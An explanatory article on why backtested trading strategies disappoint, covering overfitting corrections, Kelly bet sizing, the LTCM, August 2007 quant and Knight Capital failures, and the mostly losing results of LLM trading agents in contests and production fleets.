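| Worthless strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio over five years | Years of data that would bring it down to 1 |
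|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2 | 24 |

An AI can write and test a million trading rules far faster than a person can, but it has no more years of prices to test them on. Unless it keeps a strict count of its attempts, its speed makes it more likely to find a worthless rule that looks good.

Even simple trading rules can look profitable on random prices if enough of them are tried. Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices, then searched for the best day of the month to trade, number of days to hold, loss at which to exit, and choice between buying and selling short. They tried 8,800 combinations, and the best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that ignored the other attempts put the chance that its true ratio was below zero at less than 1%. Many of the combinations were nearly the same, so there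 were far fewer than 8,800 independent attempts. If all of them had been independent, the formula for the highest ratio expected by chance would have predicted an even higher one.

If past returns don't affect future ones, an overfitted strategy earns nothing on average after the backtest, before trading costs. But Bailey and colleagues also simulated strategies whose total profits tend to drift back to a long-run level. The strategy with the best backtest had usually risen furthest above that level, so it tended to lose money afterwards.

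### Allowing for the number of attempts

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, propose a correction. Their measure is

Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + ¼ × (kurtosis − 1) × SR²)]

SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per period, such as a month, and T is the number of periods. SR₀ is the Sharpe ratio expected from the best of N worthless strategies. It equals the bracket in the previous formula multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios of all the strategies tried. Φ converts the result into a confidence level between 0 and 1. Skewness is negative for strategies that usually gain a little and occasionally lose a lot. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme returns are more common.

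Suppose the best of 1,000 strategies has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2 over 60 months, or 0.58 a month. If it were the only strategy tried, SR₀ would be zero and the confidence level would be above 0.999. With 1,000 strategies tried, SR₀ is about 0.42 a month, and the confidence level falls to 0.87. If the returns also have a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, it falls to 0.76. Researchers usually ask for at least 0.95.

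Investors often use a cruder correction and cut every backtested Sharpe ratio in half. Harvey and Liu think this is a serious mistake, because it is too harsh on very high ratios and too lenient on middling ones. They take a strategy with a ratio of 0.75 over 20 years, which has a chance of only 0.0008 of arising by luck in a single test. If a researcher has tried 200 independent strategies, the chance that at least one will do this well by luck is

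1 − (1 − 0.0008)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.15

A single test with a ratio of only 0.32 would be equally convincing. The correction requires an accurate value for N, the number of strategies tested, and a trader who reads about a strategy usually can't know how many others its inventor discarded.

These corrections make it harder to mistake luck for skill, but they also reject some real edges. *The Statistical Limit of Arbitrage* (2023) shows that when excess returns are small and rare, traders can't reliably learn where they are, so the best Sharpe ratio they can achieve is lower than it would be if they already knew.

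Suppose a trader tests 1,000 rules on five years of data. Ten of them have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and the rest are worthless. About 22 of the worthless rules will have a t-statistic above 2, along with only about two of the good ones. If she raises the threshold to 3, about one worthless rule passes and probably none of the good ones do. No threshold lets her pick out the ten good rules. Suppose another trader knows enough about the market to reject most of the bad ideas before testing, so she tries only 20 rules, including the same ten good ones. About two good rules still pass the threshold of 2, but a worthless one passes only about once in four or five such searches. Her specialised knowledge gives her a reason, independent of past prices, to expect a rule to work, and a cleverer analysis of the same prices can't fully replace it.

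### What happens once strategies go live

Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez studied 215 rule-based strategies that 15 investment banks sold to clients. According to LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in backtests and 0.31 in live trading. The typical strategy's ratio fell by 73%, whereas investors usually allow for a 50% fall.

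The sample may make the banks look better than they were. The three researchers chose the 215 strategies from a database of about 3,000, keeping those with enough data, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). That could exclude strategies that banks quickly withdrew. A later analysis, described in *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace*, found that the ratios of withdrawn strategies had fallen by 90%. But overfitting may not explain the whole fall. Banks find it easiest to sell a strategy after similar ones have had several good years, and the backtest includes those years.

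Amateurs' backtests have been even less informative. Quantopian was a website where people wrote and tested their own trading programs. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), by Wiecki, Campbell and two other Quantopian employees, compared the backtests of 888 programs with their later results. LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies* reports that individual backtest measures explained only 1–2% of the variation in later performance. But the later period lasted only about nine months, so even a perfect measure of skill would have explained little. If the programs' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, knowing them exactly would have explained roughly 15%. Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more often someone had backtested a program, the more its later results fell short of the backtest, as overfitting would cause.

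A promising result can fade even in a careful test. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast S&P 500 share moves from company news. They chose their methods on data from the second half of 2025 and did not look at the results for January to July 2026 until they had fixed their plan. They also hid company names, because a language model might remember what happened to a company during the test period. The model's information coefficient was 0.065 in the last quarter of 2025, with a t-statistic of 3.6, but only 0.020 in January to July 2026, with a t-statistic of 1.7. Trading rules with Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 on the 2025 data failed in 2026, and none of the strategies the researchers had specified in advance survived both trading costs and the deflated Sharpe ratio.

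### The Kelly rule

Even a trader who knows that her edge is real can lose her money by betting too much. Suppose she can make the same even-odds bet over and over and wins with probability p. She stakes a fraction f of her wealth each time, so a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After many bets she will have won about a fraction p of them. The average growth in the logarithm of her wealth is then

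growth per bet = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

If she raises her stake slightly, the wins contribute more in proportion to p ÷ (1 + f), and the losses take away more in proportion to (1 − p) ÷ (1 − f). Growth is fastest when these are equal:

p × (1 − f) = (1 − p) × (1 + f), so f = 2p − 1

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the rule in the 1950s. With a 60% chance of winning, the best stake is 20% of wealth. The table shows what happens to $100 after 100 such bets.

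| Stake | Growth per bet | Typical result | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | $240 | $270 |
| 10% | 1.5% | $450 | $724 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $749 | $5,050 |
| 30% | 1.5% | $437 | $33,900 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $78 | $220,000 |
| 60% | −8.5% | 2 cents | $8.4 million |

The typical result is what she has if she wins 60 of the 100 bets. If she stakes more than about 39% of her wealth each time, the typical result is a loss, even though every bet is in her favour. At a stake of 40%, one win and one loss leave her with 1.4 × 0.6 = 84% of what she had, and winning 60 bets out of 100 isn't enough to make up for this. The average result keeps rising with the stake because a very few lucky players would end up with enormous sums.

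*Sleeping Kelly* (2025) discusses a similar coin from a 2016 paper by Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann. Heads adds 50% to the player's money and tails takes away 40%, so the average gain is 5% per flip. But one head and one tail multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who keeps reinvesting everything will almost certainly lose nearly all of it. If she split her money across 1,000 coins each round and flipped them together, she would gain close to 5% per round. A trader can get some of this benefit by making many independent bets at once.

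The economist Paul Samuelson objected to the Kelly rule because people may reasonably want something other than the fastest long-run growth. Most people are more cautious than the rule assumes and should bet less. Someone who cared only about the average outcome would stake everything on every favorable bet. With a 60% chance of winning each one, she would have about a one in 27,000 chance of getting through 20 bets without losing everything.

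### Misjudging a real edge

The Kelly rule requires the trader to know p, which in markets she has to estimate. Suppose she wins 55% of the time but believes that she wins 65%. She stakes 30%, although the best stake is 10%. Her growth per bet is

0.55 × ln(1.3) + 0.45 × ln(0.7) ≈ −0.016

She loses about 1.6% of her wealth per bet in the long run, or about 80% over 100 bets, even though her edge is real. If she had staked 10%, she would have gained about 0.5% per bet. For small edges, wealth shrinks in the long run when the stake is more than about twice the best stake, so a trader who follows the Kelly rule loses money if she thinks her edge is more than about twice as large as it is.

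The banks' backtests overstated the Sharpe ratio about fourfold. For an investment strategy, the stake corresponds to leverage, and growth above the cash rate is approximately

leverage × return above cash − ½ × (leverage × volatility)²

which is greatest when leverage equals the return above cash divided by the square of the volatility. Suppose a strategy has a volatility of 10% and earned 12% above cash in its backtest, for a Sharpe ratio of 1.2. The best leverage would be 0.12 ÷ 0.1² = 12. If the strategy really earns 3.1% above cash, an account with twelvefold leverage grows at 37% − 72% = −35% a year, and a typical investor loses about 30% of her money every year. With leverage of 3.1 she would have gained almost 5% a year above cash. Bailey and colleagues make the same point about backtests that combine a real insight with some overfitting: because the results look so good, traders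 borrow too much.

Many traders protect themselves by betting half of what the rule recommends. With a 60% chance of winning, a stake of 10% still gives about three-quarters of the maximum growth. The trader who mistakes 55% for 65% would stake 15%, and her wealth would grow slowly instead of shrinking.

### Betting on a coin known to be biased

Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested how people bet when they know their edge. They gave 61 people, mostly economics or finance students and young professionals at finance firms, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players could bet any part of their balance on either side, as often as the program allowed, and would receive their final balance, up to a maximum. They learned that the maximum was $250 only if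 they placed a bet that could take them there.

Haghani and Dewey simulated players who always staked the same fraction of their money on heads. About 95% of those staking 10%, 15% or 20% reached the $250 maximum, compared with about 70% of those staking 5% or 40%. Staking 40% shrinks wealth in the long run, but a player who gets lucky early can stop when she reaches the maximum.

The real players did much worse. Only 21% reached the maximum, which Haghani and Dewey defined as finishing with at least $200. Another 28% went bust, finishing with less than $2. In all, a third ended with less than the $25 they were given. The average payout was $91.

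Players bet 15% of their money on average, which would have been sensible if they had kept to it, but they often switched between very small and very large bets. Eighteen staked everything on a single flip, and some doubled their bets after losses. Two-thirds bet on tails at least once, and almost half did so more than five times. Those who bet on tails a lot tended to do so just after a run of heads, as if tails were due.

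The players were risking $25 that someone had just given them, and some may have taken wild risks for fun. People would probably be more careful with their savings. But the players knew exactly what their edge was, paid no spread and faced no better-informed opponents, and no trader has all of these advantages.

Only five of the 61 said they had heard of the Kelly rule, and it didn't seem to help two of them, as one barely doubled his money and the other only broke even. Today's language models can easily state the rule, but they may still not follow it. In the AI trading game from Elm Wealth, the firm Haghani founded, Gemini bet almost 12 times its bankroll. Even an AI that always followed the rule would need a good estimate of its win rate, which it can get only by making a lot of bets.

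### How soon a mistake shows

A trader who doesn't borrow may never find out that she has no skill. Suppose she holds 30 shares and, like the individual investors in Taiwan, loses about one percentage point a year through poor choices, before commissions and taxes. With the figures used earlier, her portfolio's return differs from the market's by about 6.7 points in a typical year, so her t-statistic would take almost 180 years to reach −2. On $10,000 she loses about $100 a year, and she may well beat the market in nearly half of those years.

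With leverage, a much smaller price movement is enough to wipe out the account. Suppose she borrows to buy a share index that moves about 1% a day with no trend, and holds it until her own money is gone.

| Leverage | Fall that uses up her money | Time within which half of such accounts are gone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | about 220 trading days |
| 20 | 5% | about 55 trading days |
| 50 | 2% | about 9 trading days |

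Even if a trader is right 55% of the time and bets once a day, it would take about 19 months of results to show that she has an edge. With fifty-fold leverage, she will probably have lost everything within two weeks. In practice her broker would sell her holdings a little sooner than that, before her money ran out. Lenders have forced much larger and better-informed traders to sell in the same way.

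## Three expert failures in 1998, 2007 and 2012

### Long-Term Capital Management

Former Salomon Brothers bond traders started the American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1994. Two of its partners, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, shared the 1997 Nobel Prize in economics. The fund mostly used arbitrage, which means buying one asset and selling short a close substitute that costs more, expecting the two prices to converge.

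For example, a 30-year US government bond issued six months ago usually costs slightly less than one issued last week, because the newest bond is the easiest to buy and sell. Suppose the older bond costs $99, the newer one costs $100, and the gap will close within a year. A fund that buys the older bond and shorts the newer one earns $1. That is a poor return on $99, so LTCM borrowed to increase it. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.7 billion of its own capital and more than 25 times as much in assets. It also held derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other prices, covering more than $1 trillion of underlying assets.

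With 25-fold leverage, a fund puts up about $4 to hold the older bond, which is worth about $100. If the $1 gap closes, the fund gains 25%. If the gap first widens to $3, it loses half of its money. To get back to 25-fold leverage, it must close half of the trade by selling the cheap bond and buying the expensive one. That pushes the prices further apart, so other funds with the same trade lose money and have to close part of theirs.

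On 17 August 1998 Russia defaulted on some of its government bonds. Investors rushed into the safest and most easily traded assets, many of which LTCM had sold short. The fund lost $550 million on 21 August alone, according to Khandani and Lo's *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007), and about 44% of its capital over the month. Its partners knew a great deal about what their bonds were worth, but much less about how many banks and funds had copied their trades and how soon those imitators would run out of money.

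By the third week of September LTCM had about $600 million left. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a sudden sale of its positions would damage many other firms, so it brought the fund's main lenders and trading partners together. On 23 September fourteen of them agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve contributed no money. The new owners sold the positions gradually and by early 2000 had recovered their investment with a small profit. The positions were therefore probably worth more than their panic prices, though LTCM may still have paid too much for some of them.

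Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny had described this danger a year earlier, in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). In their model, arbitrageurs know for certain what an asset will eventually be worth. Other investors are too pessimistic about it, and the arbitrageurs buy it with money that clients have entrusted to them. If we treat the whole supply as one share,

price = true value − pessimism + arbitrageurs' money

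Suppose the true value is $100, the pessimism amounts to $30 and the arbitrageurs have $20, so the price is $90. If the pessimism grows to $40 before it disappears, the arbitrageurs lose money. Their clients can't tell whether the trade was bad or good but badly timed, so they may withdraw some of their money.

| For every $1 the arbitrageurs lose, clients withdraw | Arbitrageurs' remaining money | Price |
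|---|---|---|
| nothing | $17 | $77 |
| another $1 | $12 | $72 |
| another $2 | $0 | $60 |

In the last case the arbitrageurs have nothing left to invest, even though their forecast was right throughout and anyone who buys at $60 will earn 67%. A lender who demands more collateral has the same effect as a client who withdraws. The gap in this model survives because the people who exploit it lose their capital as it widens, whereas the gap between 3Com and Palm survived because traders couldn't borrow enough shares to exploit it.

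### Three days in August 2007

Funds that traded shares by computer came through LTCM's collapse almost unharmed. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found this without access to any fund's records by simulating a simple version of such funds' trading. Every day their strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better, taking larger positions in shares whose returns were further from the average. It buys and shorts equal dollar amounts, so it has little exposure to the market as a whole. On 21 August 1998, when LTCM lost $550 million, the strategy gained 1.04%.

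The strategy makes money when prices bounce back. Someone who has to sell a large holding quickly pushes the price down temporarily, and whoever buys from them is paid for the service through the lower price, much as a market maker is. The strategy loses money when the previous day's price movements continue, which can happen if a large fund needs several days to sell what it owns.

Before trading costs, the strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. Over those years, more and more money went into similar strategies. By the start of 2007, hedge funds of this general type in one industry database managed more than $160 billion. Khandani and Lo calculated how much leverage would have made up for the shrinking profits. They measured leverage as the value of shares bought plus the value of shares sold short, divided by the fund's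 capital. The returns above assume leverage of 2 to 1. To earn as much in 2006 as in 1998, a fund needed nearly 8 to 1, or about $4 of shares bought and $4 sold short for every $1 of capital.

The table shows the second week of August 2007.

| Day | S&P 500 | Strategy at 2 to 1 | Strategy at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 August | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
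| Wednesday 8 August | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

At 8 to 1 leverage, the strategy lost 27% of its capital in three days and then recovered most of it in one. Real funds lost on a similar scale. Khandani and Lo quote press reports from that month. These said that a Renaissance Technologies fund was down 8.7% for August, Tykhe Capital's largest fund was down about 20%, and a Goldman Sachs fund had lost more than 30% in a week. Goldman's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

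Returns that follow a bell curve practically never move by 25 standard deviations. Khandani and Lo sensibly conclude that the funds' estimates of their risk were wrong. The funds had calculated volatility from years in which nobody had sold such a portfolio in a hurry, and those calm years had encouraged them to borrow more.

### The evidence for forced selling

Khandani and Lo proposed that at least one large fund had to sell its portfolio quickly, and that this moved the prices of everything in it. Funds with similar portfolios then lost money and cut their own positions, which moved prices further. They illustrate this with a deliberately pointless strategy in which several large funds buy all American shares with odd identification numbers and short all those with even ones. If one fund closes its positions, odd-numbered shares fall, even-numbered shares rise, and all the other funds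 lose money, whether or not the strategy was any good.

Several facts fit the proposal. The stock market rose on 7 and 8 August, so the sellers were probably not ordinary funds that only own shares. The simulated losses were also greatest where large quant funds would have been busiest, between the smallest companies, which are hard to trade in bulk, and the largest, which offered the strategy almost no profit. Over the three days, at 2 to 1 leverage, the strategy lost 9.3% in the fourth-smallest tenth of companies and 3.5% in the largest tenth, and it gained 2.5% in the smallest tenth. The rebound is further evidence, because a hurried sale moves prices only for a while, whereas a change in the companies' prospects would probably have had a lasting effect.

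A year later, in a second paper called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) looked for traces of the sellers in trading records. They built five portfolios, each based on a measure that quant funds commonly use. Three measures identify cheap companies, such as those with a low share price relative to the value of their assets in the accounts. The other two identify companies whose shares have risen recently and companies whose earnings have grown. Each portfolio buys the top tenth of companies on its measure and shorts the bottom tenth.

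If funds were getting out of portfolios like these, the shares at the top and bottom of each ranking should have changed hands unusually often. Khandani and Lo measured how much of the variation in trading activity between shares the rankings could explain. The figure was below 5% every day before July 2007, began to rise in late July and passed 10% in early August. The three portfolios of cheap companies had been losing value since the start of July.

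Trading also became more expensive before the crisis. Khandani and Lo estimate that by 26 July a $5,000 order moved a share's price as much as a $353,000 order had on 2 July. This probably exaggerates the change, because their formula assumes that price impact grows with the logarithm of order size. Their measure of impact had risen by half. If impact instead grows with the square root of order size, as the square-root law holds, that rise would make a $5,000 order equivalent to an earlier order of about $11,000.

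In their simulations based on the records, a brief wave of selling began at 10:45 a.m. on 1 August and ended at about 11:30. A longer one began with shares in financial companies when the market opened on Monday 6 August, and lasted until 1 p.m. So the selling seems to have begun before the first bad day in the table.

Khandani and Lo think the losses became so severe on 8 August because the firms that usually step in to buy had withdrawn. To test this, they simulated a trader who, every five minutes, buys the shares that have just fallen most and shorts those that have just risen most. On 1 August, the trader's positions earned an average of 0.05% when held for five minutes and 0.07% when held for an hour. On 8 August, they lost 0.19% and 0.62%. By 2007, hedge funds did much of the work that official market makers had once done, but unlike the market makers, they had no duty to keep trading,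 and a fund that was losing money could stop.

All of this evidence is indirect, as both papers stress. Khandani and Lo had no records from any fund, bank or broker, so they don't know who sold first or whether a lender forced the sale. They suspect that losses on mortgage investments led some large institution to raise cash by selling its shares, which were easier to sell, but they also allow that several managers may have independently decided to reduce their borrowing. They wrote in the first paper that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but doubted this in the second because each firm could see only its own part. The claim that many similar portfolios were sold at about the same time is well supported by prices, trading volumes and the rebound, but who started the selling, and why, is a guess.

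### Funds that held and funds that cut

Suppose a fund had $100 at the close of trading on 6 August and ran the simulated strategy at 8 to 1 leverage, with $400 of shares held long and $400 sold short. The table shows how much money it would have had on the evening of 10 August, depending on what it did in between. The figures ignore trading costs and assume that the fund's own sales didn't move prices.

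| What the fund did | Capital on 10 August |
|---|---|
| Kept trading at the same size all week | $96 |
| Closed all positions on the evening of 7 August | $95 |
| Halved its positions on the evening of 8 August | $90 |
| Closed all positions on the evening of 8 August | $84 |
| Halved its positions on the evening of 9 August | $84 |
| Closed all positions on the evening of 9 August | $73 |

Getting out after the first bad day was almost as good as staying in. Most funds probably didn't cut that early, because a loss of 4.64% at such leverage was unpleasant but not yet alarming. The worst choice was to wait until the losses were frightening and then sell, and Khandani and Lo believe many managers did something like this. They write that investors who reduced their risk during August suffered most, while many who took a longer view made money that month, but they give no figures for either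 group. An index of market-neutral share funds lost only 0.39% over the month.

The strategy in the table chooses new positions every day. The 2008 paper also tracks positions that a trader sets up once and then leaves alone, at leverage of 2 to 1. Positions based on price movements on 6 August were down 1.8% after two days but up 3.4% after five. Positions based on 8 August lost 4.0% on the first day but were up 8.2% after five. People who bought when nearly everyone else was selling therefore did very well if they could keep the shares for a week.

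Whether the fund could hold on depended partly on its lenders. By the evening of 9 August its $800 of positions were backed by only $73 of capital, so its leverage had risen from 8 to 11 without any new borrowing. A lender who insisted on 8 to 1 would have made it close about $220 of positions, more than a quarter of the total, just before the rebound. Khandani and Lo say that holding on took both courage and "the credit lines".

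A manager also could not have known on Thursday night that the selling was over. In 1998 the prices that hurt LTCM kept moving against it for about five weeks after Russia's default. A fund determined to hold the same positions would have run out of money. Losses over the first three days looked much alike in both cases, but the amount that other funds still had to sell was different.

### Knight Capital

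In 2011 and 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in shares listed in the United States, for itself and its customers. On the morning of 1 August 2012 it accidentally acquired billions of dollars of shares and lost more than $460 million on them, though there was no problem with its forecasts. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

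The fault was in SMARS, a Knight program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the program. They didn't retest Power Peg, so they didn't notice that it would no longer stop when the customer's order was filled.

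The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code to take part. The programmers reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order. Setting it to "yes" had once switched on Power Peg and would now switch on the new function. This was safe only if they also removed Power Peg from every server. From 27 July a technician copied the new code onto the servers in stages, but missed one of the eight. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody checked it.

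When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending out orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each order. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unintended shareholdings in 80 companies and unintended short positions of about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

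Knight's trades moved many of the prices. In 75 of the stocks, it accounted for more than a fifth of trading while the price moved by more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half of trading and the price moved by more than 10%. The SEC doesn't break down the loss, which came to about 7% of the positions, but price impact probably explains much of it. Knight pushed prices up as it bought and down as it sold, and then had to reverse the trades. As in Kyle's model, other traders couldn't tell that the orders were a mistake.

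Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the damage:

- Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them when they arrived.
- The unwanted shares went into an account with a limit of $2 million. Nothing stopped orders when the account passed that limit, which at the morning's average pace it would have done in about a second.
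- Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged behind when trading was heavy. The same account also collected positions from other sources, so they couldn't quickly see where these came from.
- Knight capped the prices at which SMARS could trade, but the cap didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, and the 212 orders were of that kind.

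The staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They had no instructions on when to disconnect a broken program from the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, but Power Peg was still on those servers, so new orders set it off there as well.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, the loss threatened the firm's survival. A group of investors put in $400 million within days, and in July 2013 Knight's parent company merged with GETCO, another electronic trading firm. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in a case the SEC called its first under a 2010 rule on how brokers control their access to the markets.

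### Which gaps could have been closed

Knight lacked a fact about its own computers that it could easily have found. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the new code could have prevented the event. A fresh test of Power Peg in 2005, or a system that treated the 97 emails as warnings, could also have prevented it. No competitor was hiding the fact, and skill at judging share prices would not have helped.

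Knowing in advance which test to run is harder. In October 2011 Knight used invented data for a weekend test of its backup systems. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm then made changes to prevent the same mistake, such as adding a checklist item. According to the SEC, it never considered more broadly whether its systems could stop mistaken orders from any cause. An automatic limit on the size of the firm's positions would have worked against both faults, and against faults nobody had thought of. A careful newcomer, human or AI, can set up such a limit before making any trades.

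The quant funds of 2007 lacked facts that other firms were keeping secret. A fund could have suspected that its strategy was crowded, because anyone who did the calculations could see that profits had been shrinking for a decade while more money came in. The signs from July 2007 that Khandani and Lo found were also in trading records that existed at the time, and a fast enough analyst might have noticed them before 7 August. But Goldman Sachs's fund managers wrote soon afterwards that they doubted there had been any obvious early warning, and nobody could have calculated from public records how much the sellers still had to sell. That depended on the books of private firms and on decisions that their managers and lenders had not yet made.

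A trader can protect herself from such a gap in her knowledge by borrowing less, even if she doesn't close it. The table shows the simulated strategy's returns at different levels of leverage.

| Leverage | Average daily return in 2007, before costs | Loss from 7 to 9 August |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.13% | 7% |
| 4 to 1 | 0.26% | 14% |
| 8 to 1 | 0.52% | 27% |

With leverage of 2 to 1, a fund could have held its positions through the week without trouble from its lenders. But it would have earned a quarter as much in ordinary times, and trading costs would have taken much of that. Khandani and Lo compare the funds' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. The funds would be safer if they all borrowed less, but each has a reason to borrow more than the others because investors move their money to whichever fund reports the best returns. The Kelly rule doesn't settle how much to borrow either,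 because it requires the odds of a disaster, and the funds' records contained no such disaster.

LTCM lies somewhere in between. Its partners could not have learned who had copied their trades, but they could have asked how those trades would do if every similar fund had to sell at once. A harsher test of this would have shown that they should borrow less.

### Are these cases famous because they are rare?

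Nobody can estimate how often expert firms fail from a list of the most spectacular failures, and on most days nothing like these three cases occurs. Somebody who expects trading to be easy for a capable AI is therefore partly right to object that the cases are famous because they are so rare. The quant strategies recovered, and Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy resumed its slow upward path after the second week of August 2007.

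Some strategies earn steady profits by accepting a small chance of a very large loss. Khandani and Lo ask readers to choose between two gambles. The first pays $25,000 or $75,000 with equal probability, for an average gain of $50,000. The second has a 98% chance of paying $100,000 and a 2% chance of losing $1 million, for an average gain of $78,000. They say there is no correct choice, because it depends on how much risk a person wants. Hurricane insurers choose something like the second gamble, and do well as long as they keep enough capital for a bad year.

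A trader can take the riskier gamble without knowing it. If she took it once a month, she would have about a 30% chance of going five years without a loss. Her record would then show a gain of exactly $100,000 every month, and she would conclude from any standard calculation that she had an extraordinary edge and should borrow as much as she could. The ordinary gains come with the risk of the rare loss, so leaving the loss out because it is rare makes the strategy look better than it is.

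Larger losses also get more publicity. The public knows about Knight's $7.5 million mistake of October 2011 mainly because the SEC was investigating a loss 60 times as large. Firms have little reason to announce smaller losses from faulty software or forced sales, so these may be fairly common. Where large failures are rare among professional firms, it is partly because the firms have spare capital, tested systems and lenders who know them, all of which a newcomer has to build up.

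Small traders have one protection that Knight lacked. The rule that Knight broke also requires brokers to block orders above a credit limit set for each customer, so faulty software in a $10,000 account could lose the whole account but couldn't buy billions of dollars of shares. Small traders are less protected from a forced sale than LTCM was. LTCM's lenders spent days negotiating a rescue because its collapse would have hurt them too. A broker can sell a small customer's shares the same day, and nobody else has a reason to save the account.

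## How AI trading systems have performed

Most of the AI traders tested in public are LLM trading agents. Such a program sends a large language model the latest prices, some news and a list of current holdings, then places the buy and sell orders the model returns. These models were trained on far more text about companies and finance than most amateur traders have read, but they usually receive only public information and take seconds to respond.

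### Agents with real money

In October 2025 a company called Nof1 started a contest called Alpha Arena, giving six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies until early November. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and allow heavy borrowing. Reports of the final balances differ, but roughly, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained more than 20% and DeepSeek V3.1 gained about 5%. The models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI lost between 30% and a little over 60%.

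The contest was too short to measure skill. Suppose an agent holds coins that move 3% a day, with fivefold leverage. Over 17 days its account will typically rise or fall by

5 × 3% × √17 ≈ 62%

A gain of 20% is a third of that, so the winner could easily have had no edge. The losses are equally weak evidence that the losers were worse at forecasting. In Nof1's later contests, only six of the 32 results were profits, far fewer than half. But agents that trade at the same time tend to win and lose together, so these results are much weaker evidence than 32 independent ones would be.

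Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two much larger fleets that their firm, DX Research Group, operated. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded memecoins, cryptocurrencies that mostly began as internet jokes, for three weeks in February and March 2026. Users funded the accounts with real ether, another cryptocurrency. About every five minutes, a version of Qwen decided whether each account should buy, sell or wait. Only 16% of the accounts finished with a profit, and the median account ended with about half of its money. Users together still withdrew 92% of what they had deposited, so the worst percentage losses probably fell on small accounts.

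The rules would have been hard on any trader. Every purchase or sale cost 2.3%, so an agent that bought and then sold with its whole account 15 times would have lost half of it even if prices had never moved. The agents also crowded into the same trades. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts, all prompting the same model in much the same way, bought the same coin within one hour.

The second fleet had between 500 and 599 agents and traded perpetual futures from June to August 2026. Most accounts held $10,000 in simulated money and traded at live prices. By 26 July the fleet had lost $217,000 after fees and $148,000 before fees. Its trades therefore lost money even without fees, whereas fees may explain much of the first fleet's losses.

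Barton and colleagues compared the second fleet with 1,961 human traders who had between $1,000 and $100,000 on the same exchange. The agents made money on 41% of their completed trades and the humans on 50%. Over one week in August, 15% of the agents were ahead, compared with 53% of the humans. The human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful traders. But the simulation also favoured the agents, because it charged them nothing for price impact or for holding positions and closed failing positions later than the real exchange would have.

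The agents in the second fleet ignored how risky each coin was. The table compares the least and most volatile sixths of their 6,400 closed positions.

| | Calmest sixth | Wildest sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Price volatility per hour | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| Median leverage | 5 | 5 |
| Positions the exchange closed by force | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Median return | −0.11% | −0.98% |

Under the Kelly rule, if two coins have the same Sharpe ratio but one is 5.7 times as volatile, the best leverage for the more volatile coin is 5.7 times lower. The agents used the same leverage for both kinds of coin and put slightly more money into the more volatile ones. Forced closures ended about 3% of positions but caused 74% of gross losses.

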